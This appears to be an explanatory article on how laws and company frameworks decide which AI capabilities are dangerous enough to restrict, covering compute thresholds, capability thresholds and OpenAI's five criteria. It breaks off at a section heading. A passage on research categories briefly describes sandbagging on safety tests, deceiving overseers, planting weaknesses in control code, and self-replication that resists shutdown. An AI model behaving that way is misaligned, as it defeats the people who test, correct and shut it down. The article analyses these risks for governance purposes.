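# Multi-criteria tests for designating AI capabilities as dangerous enough to restrict

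## What is a test for designating a dangerous AI capability?

A test for designating a dangerous AI capability is a procedure for deciding whether something an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do is dangerous enough to need special restrictions. Governments write such tests into law, and AI companies include them in their safety policies. The resulting decision is a *designation*, a formal ruling that a capability, a model or, in other fields, a substance belongs to a restricted class.

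Most of these tests are recent. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies committed to naming the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Some tests set a threshold on a single measure, most often the computing power used to train a model. Others, including those in the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI's safety framework and some American bills, combine several criteria in different ways. It is hard to tell from AI alone which design works better, because the tests have produced few decisions so far. There is a longer record in sport, where anti-doping authorities have used a test with three criteria since 2004.

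### Capabilities, models and uses

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or an AI system can perform "in specific conditions", and how competently they can do so. A model is the computer program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models plus whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window, a content filter or access to the web. A use is what somebody does with the system.

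Finding unknown flaws in software is a capability that several models may have. A hospital's security staff can use one of those models to repair the hospital's network, and a criminal gang can use the same model to break into it.

The phrase about conditions matters because a model's capabilities depend on more than the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that capabilities increasingly also come from the software around a model and the computing power that runs it. Many models, for example, do better on hard questions when they have more time. So evaluators can't say whether a model has a given capability until they specify the tools, time and instructions it gets.

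Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. For example, a model might be able to deceive its user but rarely do so. A test for misuse risk can focus mostly on capability, because the person misusing the model supplies the intent. But a test for the risk that a model will act badly unprompted also needs to measure propensity.

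Every restriction ultimately applies to a person or company and concerns some model or use, because a capability itself cannot be fined. A rule therefore has to choose which of these to list.

Regulating a list of specific uses leaves developers free to experiment and lets lawmakers target harms they already understand. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some of the worst dangers form during training, before there is any use to regulate, and that eventual users will have little ability to detect them. Lawmakers would also have to foresee the uses of a technology designed to be general-purpose.

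If a regulator lists specific models, it is clear which systems are covered and who made them. But new models arrive quickly, and danger can come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one highly autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological data and one much weaker model that has it, neither of which would look alarming on its own.

Listing dangerous capabilities ties regulation more closely to the harm than other criteria do, and the list can outlast any particular model. But capabilities are hard to measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that developers generally cannot measure a capability until they have finished training the model, and that even then the measurement is far less certain than a count of computing operations. Developers also have a reason not to look for dangerous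 properties if finding one subjects them to regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these problems by regulating companies according to how much they spend on AI research.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the law has to name the abilities that come before a catastrophe, rather than forbid whatever might lead to one. A prohibition that refers only to the final harm cannot operate until the harm has happened.

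In practice, a regime often combines these. It lists a capability in general terms, sets a *capability threshold* (a level of ability that triggers restrictions, such as being able to give material help in making a biological weapon), and then assesses whether particular models reach it. Deciding what belongs on the list is separate from deciding whether a given model has the capability, and either decision can be wrong even if the other is right.

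### What a restriction can require

A restriction is any duty or limit that follows from a designation. The mildest requires a developer to report to a government what it is training and what its tests found. Safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, tighter security and monitoring of users, are the next strictest. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

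Limited access means offering a model only to approved users, or keeping its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) on the company's own machines. Raman and colleagues note that a company can withdraw a model it hosts very quickly, but nobody can effectively recall weights after their release. A designation made after the weights are released may therefore be too late to limit access.

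A pause stops training or release until the developer meets some condition, while a ban forbids it with no such condition. A ban can still leave some activities legal. The “AGI ban” post observes that the European Union's list of prohibited AI practices covers selling, deploying and using the systems, but a company can still build them internally.

The harsher the restriction, the better the test needs to be. A crude test may be adequate for a reporting duty, because if it wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer only has to do some paperwork. The same test may be indefensible for a ban, because that mistake would stop everyone from using the model.

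### One line or several criteria

A *single-threshold test* designates anything that exceeds a set value on one measure. An airline applies one when it charges extra for every suitcase over 23 kilograms. In AI, the usual measure is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

A *composite test* combines two or more criteria to reach one decision. It comes in four forms.

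| Form | What it designates | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| All-of rule | Whatever meets every criterion | A driving licence that requires a minimum age, a theory pass and a road-test pass |
| Any-of rule | Whatever meets at least one criterion | A fire alarm that sounds on smoke, on heat or when someone pulls the handle |
| Some-of rule | Whatever meets a stated number of the criteria | A bank that opens an account for anyone with two of three documents |
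| Overall assessment | Whatever the decision-maker judges to qualify after considering a list of factors | A university that considers grades, essays and references without fixed weights |

The *two-of-three rule* in anti-doping is a some-of rule.

Every test in the table except the overall assessment has *n* yes-or-no criteria and designates anything that meets at least *k* of them. An any-of rule sets *k* = 1, an all-of rule sets *k* = *n*, and the two-of-three rule has *n* = 3 and *k* = 2. Raising *k* while the criteria stay the same can only shrink the restricted class, and adding a criterion while *k* stays the same can only enlarge it. Under an all-of rule, each new criterion also raises *k*, so the class shrinks or stays the same. Adding criteria can therefore make a test stricter or looser, depending on the rule. An overall assessment has no *k* because it lists what the decision-maker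 should consider without specifying how to combine the answers.

The criteria in a composite test can themselves be thresholds. For example, a law that covers models above both a training compute threshold and a training cost threshold is an all-of rule.

### Proxies and the two errors

These tests are ultimately about risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Nobody can measure that directly from a model, so the tests use a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for risk.

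Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations* notes that compute is attractive because a developer can quantify it, a regulator can verify it, and both can estimate it before training starts. The paper also warns that a proxy for a proxy is especially prone to drift from its purpose, partly because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people start aiming at it.

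Proxies can still be legitimate. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who think training compute is a bad trigger for regulation, say that using a proxy is "in itself, no objection", since the law does it all the time. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk too, and recommend considering several criteria together where single measures are hard to quantify. This supports composite tests, but only to the extent that the criteria carry different information. Model size and training data size, for instance, track capability in much the same way as compute does, so adding them gives a regulator a useful backup but little independent information.

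An imperfect proxy produces two kinds of error. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains them with legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's hypothetical rule banning vehicles from a park. If the rule exists only to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it is *overinclusive*, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If it exists to prevent loud music, it is *underinclusive*, because people can still carry in a loudspeaker. A proxy for dangerous AI capabilities is overinclusive if it lists harmless ones and underinclusive if it leaves out dangerous ones, and it can be both at once.

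Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that designating too many capabilities as dangerous will hold back innovation and use up the attention of regulators who have little technical expertise to spare. Designating too few leaves the public exposed to harms that may be very large. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious damage.

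An evaluator who gets a model to do something dangerous has shown that the capability exists, but one who fails may only have tested the model badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, which makes a reassuring result even weaker evidence of safety. Wrongly leaving out a dangerous capability is therefore harder to detect than wrongly including a harmless one, at least before the harm occurs.

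The designer of a test can lean towards restricting too much or too little, sometimes through a statistical detail. Suppose a trial compares novices who have a model's help with novices who have only the internet, and the rule sets its threshold at a gain of 15 percentage points in their success rate. The trial finds a gain of 10 points, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) from 2 to 18. The model would be designated as dangerous if the rule uses the upper end of the interval, but not if it uses the average. Raman and colleagues set out both options, and treat an interval that overlaps the threshold as a reason to run a larger study. They generally advise leaving a margin of safety and accepting thresholds that are "good, not perfect". That advice is sensible when the missed harm would be catastrophic and the restriction is mild, but it is less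 obviously right when the restriction is a ban.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers already describe part of this choice as one between a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and a *standard*, such as an instruction to drive safely. The speed limit forbids some safe driving at 60 and allows some dangerous driving at 50, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing: lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards, when it decides whether what somebody did was acceptable. Kaplow observes, in a passage quoted in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more for people to interpret and for adjudicators to apply. A rule is therefore most worthwhile when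 the same question comes up often, as it does on a motorway. Ball and Ramakrishnan count perhaps five to ten American firms in frontier AI, and with so few cases, judging each on its merits is at least affordable.

The "AGI ban" post argues that ordinary law can tolerate fuzzy terms because society survives the occasional wrong verdict, but that a catastrophic technology leaves no room for such mistakes. Its model is nuclear control, where thresholds are as concrete as 8 kilograms of plutonium. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* develops the opposing worry that lawmakers who draw precise lines around a technology they barely understand tend to draw them in the wrong place. Both points seem right, and whether to use precise thresholds depends largely on whether anyone yet knows enough about dangerous capabilities to set one as concrete as the plutonium limit.

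Lawmakers can also leave parts of the test for others to define. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) considers how specific to be at each level, from legislation through regulation to voluntary standards. A statute might state the danger broadly and let an agency set and later revise the numerical thresholds.

A compute threshold is a rule and an overall assessment is a standard, but other composite tests can combine the two. A test that requires all of its criteria, or two of three, fixes how the criteria combine but not how clear each one is. The anti-doping test, for example, has an exact count but includes a vague criterion: whether a substance violates the "spirit of sport". Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, draws a related distinction between how finely a law differentiates types of behaviour and when that detail is added to the law.

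### The comparison with sport

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes its criteria in the World Anti-Doping Code and applies them in its Prohibited List, a list of banned substances and methods that it revises at least once a year. Its record covers more than twenty years of additions, removals and disputes under one composite test, far more than any AI regime has. As with AI capabilities, many of the substances have good uses, often as ordinary medicines, new ones keep appearing, and the people restricted have strong reasons to evade the rules. Anti-doping rules also separate the decision to list a substance from the decision that a particular athlete took it, much as an AI regime must separate listing a capability from finding it in a model. The comparison is weaker for the thing being listed, because a steroid is the same molecule in every laboratory, while an AI capability can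 appear or disappear depending on the tools and time a tester allows.

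## How do single thresholds work, and what do they catch and miss?

Lawmakers who want a single threshold have mostly chosen training compute. Raman and colleagues describe it as the common first filter for finding models that need closer oversight. AI companies mostly use levels of dangerous capability instead in their own safety policies.

### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. The European Commission (2025) gives a formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It applies to "dense" language models, which use all of their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on every piece of text:

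*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

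Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large models. This is well above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A smaller model from the same family, trained on nearly the same amount of data, is below the threshold.

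| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model in the Commission's guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Under 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models *P* should count only the parameters used per token. Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations per second and average 40% of that speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

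Deciding what to count is harder. The European Commission asks providers to include all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, not only the main training run. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Compute for safety tests and failed experiments doesn't count, nor does the compute that went into a larger "parent" model that the developer distils into a smaller one. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement.

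Excluding the parent model's compute matters most, because distillation can reproduce much of a large model's ability with a fraction of its compute. The Commission may have excluded it for practical reasons, since a developer may not know how much compute went into somebody else's model. But the official figure can then be far below the compute that a model's abilities depended on.

### The EU threshold

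Article 51 of the AI Act places a general-purpose model in a more strictly regulated class, models "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them.

A presumption is weaker than an automatic designation because the provider can contest it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop; otherwise they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵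 FLOP, using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII.

The compute threshold mostly determines who has to prove their case. The provider has to show that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in the class, while the Commission has to show that a model below it does. This seems a sensible use of a crude measure, because a mistake in either direction can be corrected.

The duties are moderate. Providers must evaluate these models (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers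 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The American threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. Llama 3.1 405B is therefore above the European threshold but below California's. California's count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same 10²⁶ figure for a reporting duty until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

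SB 53 has two tiers of duties. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

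New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same compute and revenue figures after amendments that brought it close to California's law. The version the legislature first passed used a developer's spending on training instead of its revenue. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Both states therefore have an all-of rule for the heaviest duties. The revenue criterion mainly spares small companies the cost of compliance, which is a reasonable aim, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up with billions of dollars of investment and no sales would owe only the lighter duties even if it had the most capable model in the world.

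### How many models are above the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that were probably below that level but that it could not rule out. The 33 include GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and models from companies that few people would place at the frontier, such as the oil company Aramco. The count excludes variants that developers built on the same base model.

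Forecasters expect the number of models above these thresholds to grow quickly. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicted that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. For the American threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These projections are very uncertain. Epoch's estimates for 2027 range from about 10 models in its cautious scenario to about 80 in its aggressive one. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch's dataset was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

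The growth has occurred because the thresholds have stayed fixed while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The EU threshold is about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. If the trend continued for three years after GPT-4's release in 2023, the threshold would have had to rise about a hundredfold, to near 10²⁷, to stay at half the compute of the largest model in 2026.

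### The dispute over updating the EU threshold

The AI Act was written with this problem in mind. Recital 111 calls 10²⁵ an "initial threshold" and says that it should change with algorithms and hardware. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the Act. In a Q&A, the Commission says that it could change the number, add further thresholds, or both.

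Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Epoch roughly estimates that the French company Mistral's first large model is only 10% above the current threshold, so a small increase would take it out of the presumption. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose main concern is safety, also supported a revision.

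But in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to one. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the threshold as a relic of 2023 that tens more models were about to exceed. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. Companies plan training runs months ahead, and a threshold that changes every year makes it harder for them to know their obligations.

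California has less flexibility. Under SB 53, a state agency is to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It should rise if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, which is how *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities. But if the aim is to catch every model that could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon, a rising threshold would miss some of them, since such a model doesn't become safer because better ones exist. That threshold would have to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous ability with less compute. A single number can't serve both aims, and the European debate has mostly been about the first.

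### The case for compute

The main advantage of compute is timing. *Legal Considerations* pointed out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas most capability tests need a trained model. The EU's notification duty uses this by requiring providers to report a planned run they know will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, without waiting for the result. The extra weeks or months are valuable if some dangers arise during training, or if a company might release the model's weights soon afterwards.

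Compute is also easy to check. Developers already keep records of their chips and data, because the chips are expensive, and they can work out the total in an afternoon without running experiments. The result is hard to dispute unless it is close to the threshold. Given the 30% margin, a model estimated at 1.1 × 10²⁵ could be on either side of it, but one estimated at 3.8 × 10²⁵ is well above it.

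This is less true for outsiders. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. When Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is too imprecise to decide a borderline case, so regulators need access to developers' records.

The same check is decent evidence that compute tracks ability. The models Epoch used ranged from under 10²⁴ to nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a typical error of 2.2 is small over that range, which would be unlikely if compute and test scores were unrelated. The check doesn't establish that compute tracks danger, since the tests covered things like general knowledge and mathematics.

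### What compute misses

Epoch had to restrict the comparison to fairly recent, efficient models because improvements in algorithmic efficiency change the relation between compute and performance over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, half the EU threshold.

Some models already score as if they had been trained with more compute than they used. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, used about 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch's method estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ from its test scores. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10²⁵, above it. The second gap is within the method's usual error, so it proves little by itself. In 2025, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier described a threshold that was becoming both overinclusive and underinclusive.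 He told Out-Law, a legal news service, that many models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

Training-compute thresholds also fail to count reasoning at run time. Since late 2024, developers have released models that work through a problem at length before answering. This extra computation happens when someone uses the model, so it adds nothing to training compute. A model that is harmless with ten seconds to answer might be dangerous with ten hours, but it would fall on the same side of the threshold either way. Epoch declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and similar models from their test scores for this reason. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that the EU's compute thresholds "may quickly become a poor proxy for risk", and objects that they tie the law to one way of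 building AI.

Compute thresholds also miss narrow models. A model that designs proteins or predicts how viruses mutate can be much smaller than a chatbot yet more useful to someone making a weapon. Epoch AI searched for models above 10²⁵ FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing and found none. The EU's stricter class covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes specialised ones regardless of compute. Regulators can partly fix this by setting a lower threshold for sensitive fields, as Biden's executive order did with 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But deciding in advance which fields are sensitive requires a judgement about capabilities.

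Later modification of a model is a smaller gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU threshold for an entire model. Training a model to be better at one dangerous task, or removing its safeguards, would normally take a tiny fraction of that compute.

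These are all reasons to expect that some dangerous models will fall below the compute threshold, in addition to any that developers keep there on purpose. A regulator can still use compute to decide which models to examine if it has another way to find the dangerous models below the threshold, but treating every model below it as safe would be a serious mistake.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

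Companies' safety frameworks try to measure dangerous ability more directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Google DeepMind. Staff first identify plausible ways someone could use a model to cause severe harm, and the abilities the model would need. They set a capability threshold at the point where such misuse becomes possible. They then choose test tasks and decide what score corresponds to the threshold. A model that scores lower needs no special protections against that misuse. If a model is getting close, the company forecasts when the model will reach the threshold and prepares protections in time.

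The threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and the test might be a set of laboratory problems with a pass mark of 70%. The pass mark is still a proxy, because a model could solve the problems but guide a beginner poorly in a real laboratory. Even so, the score is much more directly related to the harm than the number of operations used in training.

Few companies have set a pass mark. Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on whether they had quantified their capability thresholds. Most used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift was meaningful.

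The companies also set no measurable standards for their safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. xAI wanted to prevent certain kinds of attack from causing more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI wanted to prevent death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither said what probability of such harm would be acceptable. Without that, nobody can work out whether a capability threshold is in the right place.

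The best example of a quantified threshold was OpenAI's for AI self-improvement. A model would reach it by producing a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. An improvement that took ten months in 2024 would have to take two. An outsider with the dates could roughly check this, although people will disagree about what counts as a generation.

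The scores have several limitations. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, not what they did, and they acknowledge that their standard is aspirational. They also gave credit for any threshold, good or bad, so a company could score well with a number that was far too high. SaferAI helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that the study assessed. But the finding about vague thresholds depends less on judgement than the overall percentages do, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a number.

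Companies can also change their own thresholds. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version, published in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability. Stelling and colleagues do not say why xAI removed the thresholds. A legislature, by contrast, would have to vote in public to drop a compute threshold.

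### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. It applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Including expected speed-ups is an attempt to regain early warning, the main advantage of compute thresholds. Waiting to observe a speed-up could be dangerous, because the faster progress would already have begun.

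Even an observed speed-up would be hard to attribute to AI. A company that hires more researchers and buys more chips would make faster progress anyway, so somebody has to judge how much of the gain came from AI.

Outsiders would find it even harder to check an expected speed-up. A company can forecast training compute from a plan with known quantities of chips and data, but a forecast of how much future models will speed up research depends on the judgement of the people who make it, and in this case they work for the company that the threshold restricts.

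## Which AI rules combine several criteria, and how?

OpenAI has published the test it uses to decide which capabilities need a threshold. A capability must meet all five criteria. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission considers seven factors, with no formula for combining them. A bill before the US Congress would ban any AI system that has at least one of six traits.

### OpenAI's five criteria

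The test is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI calls the capability areas that pass *Tracked Categories*. It measures them in every release that the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for the point at which a model becomes dangerous. A capability joins the list if it creates a risk that is:

1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
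2. *Measurable*: the company can build or borrow tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: there is a plausible threat model (an account of who might do what, and how) that ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. *Net new*: without frontier AI, the same kind of attacker could not cause the same harm at that scale or cost, using tools such as those available in 2021.
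5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Suppose a model can help a novice with some basic technical training make a known pathogen by troubleshooting the laboratory work. That is a plausible path to harm, and OpenAI can measure the ability with tests for five stages of the process, from the initial idea to the release. An outbreak could kill thousands, and nobody can recall a contagious disease once it is spreading. Whether the risk is net new depends on the attacker, because OpenAI's definition treats an outcome as new if AI puts it within reach of a new kind of attacker. Governments made biological weapons long before 2021, but a novice generally could not.

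The 2021 date also matters because if OpenAI compared each model with whatever was available at the time, including the previous year's models, each one might add too little to count as new.

The five criteria overlap. If a risk has a plausible threat model that ends in severe harm, it meets the plausibility criterion once frontier AI is shown to make that path possible. Measurability differs from the others because it concerns the state of testing rather than the danger. An extremely dangerous capability could fail it, and under a rule that requires every criterion, that failure alone would keep the capability off the list.

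### What passed, and what follows from passing

Three areas met OpenAI's criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI comes closest to arguing criterion by criterion for self-improvement. It describes this risk as plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable", because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track. "Potentially" is weaker than the criterion, which requires the harm to be immediate or inevitable. So OpenAI still uses some judgement about whether a risk meets each criterion, even though the rule for combining them is strict.

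Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. A model is restricted only if it reaches one of them, and the restrictions depend on which one. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and *Critical* if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
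| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

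A model at the High level generally needs strong safeguards before release and tighter security during development, although for self-improvement OpenAI's guidelines list only the tighter security. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet specified them, and its guideline was to halt further development until it did.

Most of these thresholds contain an "or", so they are any-of rules. Deciding whether a particular model has reached one takes an overall assessment. OpenAI first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance as warning signs. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then reviews the results, requests deeper studies if it wants them, and makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The policy therefore uses three of the four composite forms, each for a different decision.

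OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. The safeguards required for a model can therefore change because of what other companies do, even if its capabilities stay the same.

### The capabilities that did not pass

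OpenAI put five other capabilities in *Research Categories*, for areas that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm:

- *Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- *Autonomous replication and adaptation* covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources.
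- *Sandbagging* is performing differently on safety tests than in real conditions, for example by deliberately doing badly.
- *Undermining safeguards* includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in the code that is supposed to control the model.
- *Nuclear and radiological* capabilities would help someone create or obtain such weapons.

The nuclear case shows how much the measurability criterion can matter, because the risk is clearly severe enough. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

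Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are on the research list for a different reason. They may not hurt anyone directly, but they can defeat the protections against things that do. OpenAI therefore proposes responses that apply to the tracked categories, even though these two capabilities failed the test themselves. If a model sandbags, testers should either find a way around it or assume a conservative upper limit on the model's real ability. If a model at the High or Critical level can undermine its safeguards, the argument that it is safe must hold despite that ability.

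Whether a risk stays on the tracked list can depend on how OpenAI draws its categories. An earlier version of the framework had a single "Model Autonomy" category. In 2025, OpenAI split it into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation, and kept only self-improvement on the list. It considered the threat models for the others too immature. A broad category can stay on the list as long as one risk within it meets the criteria, so splitting it may remove risks that don't meet them on their own.

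### Why persuasion left the list

OpenAI used to track persuasion as well. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework entirely, rather than making it a research category. OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", given the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), assigns these risks to other policies, including the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

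The company never applied the criteria one by one to persuasion. Severity is probably the main problem, because a campaign that shifts votes doesn't produce a death toll or an obvious financial cost. Some other criteria are difficult too, because propaganda is much older than 2021, its effects often build up slowly, and voters can sometimes reverse them at the next election.

But there is a reasonable case that persuasion meets some of the criteria. A model that can hold a tailored conversation with each of ten million voters, for almost no money, may be new in scale and cost even if propaganda is old. The damage might also be irremediable if the winner of a manipulated election then abolished elections. OpenAI didn't need to settle these questions, because failing one criterion was enough to remove persuasion from the list. Because it didn't specify every criterion that persuasion failed,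 outsiders can't tell what evidence would put it back.

OpenAI introduced the five criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion. The published text doesn't show whether the criteria led to the removal or the company wrote them to fit a list it already preferred.

### How the law brought manipulation back

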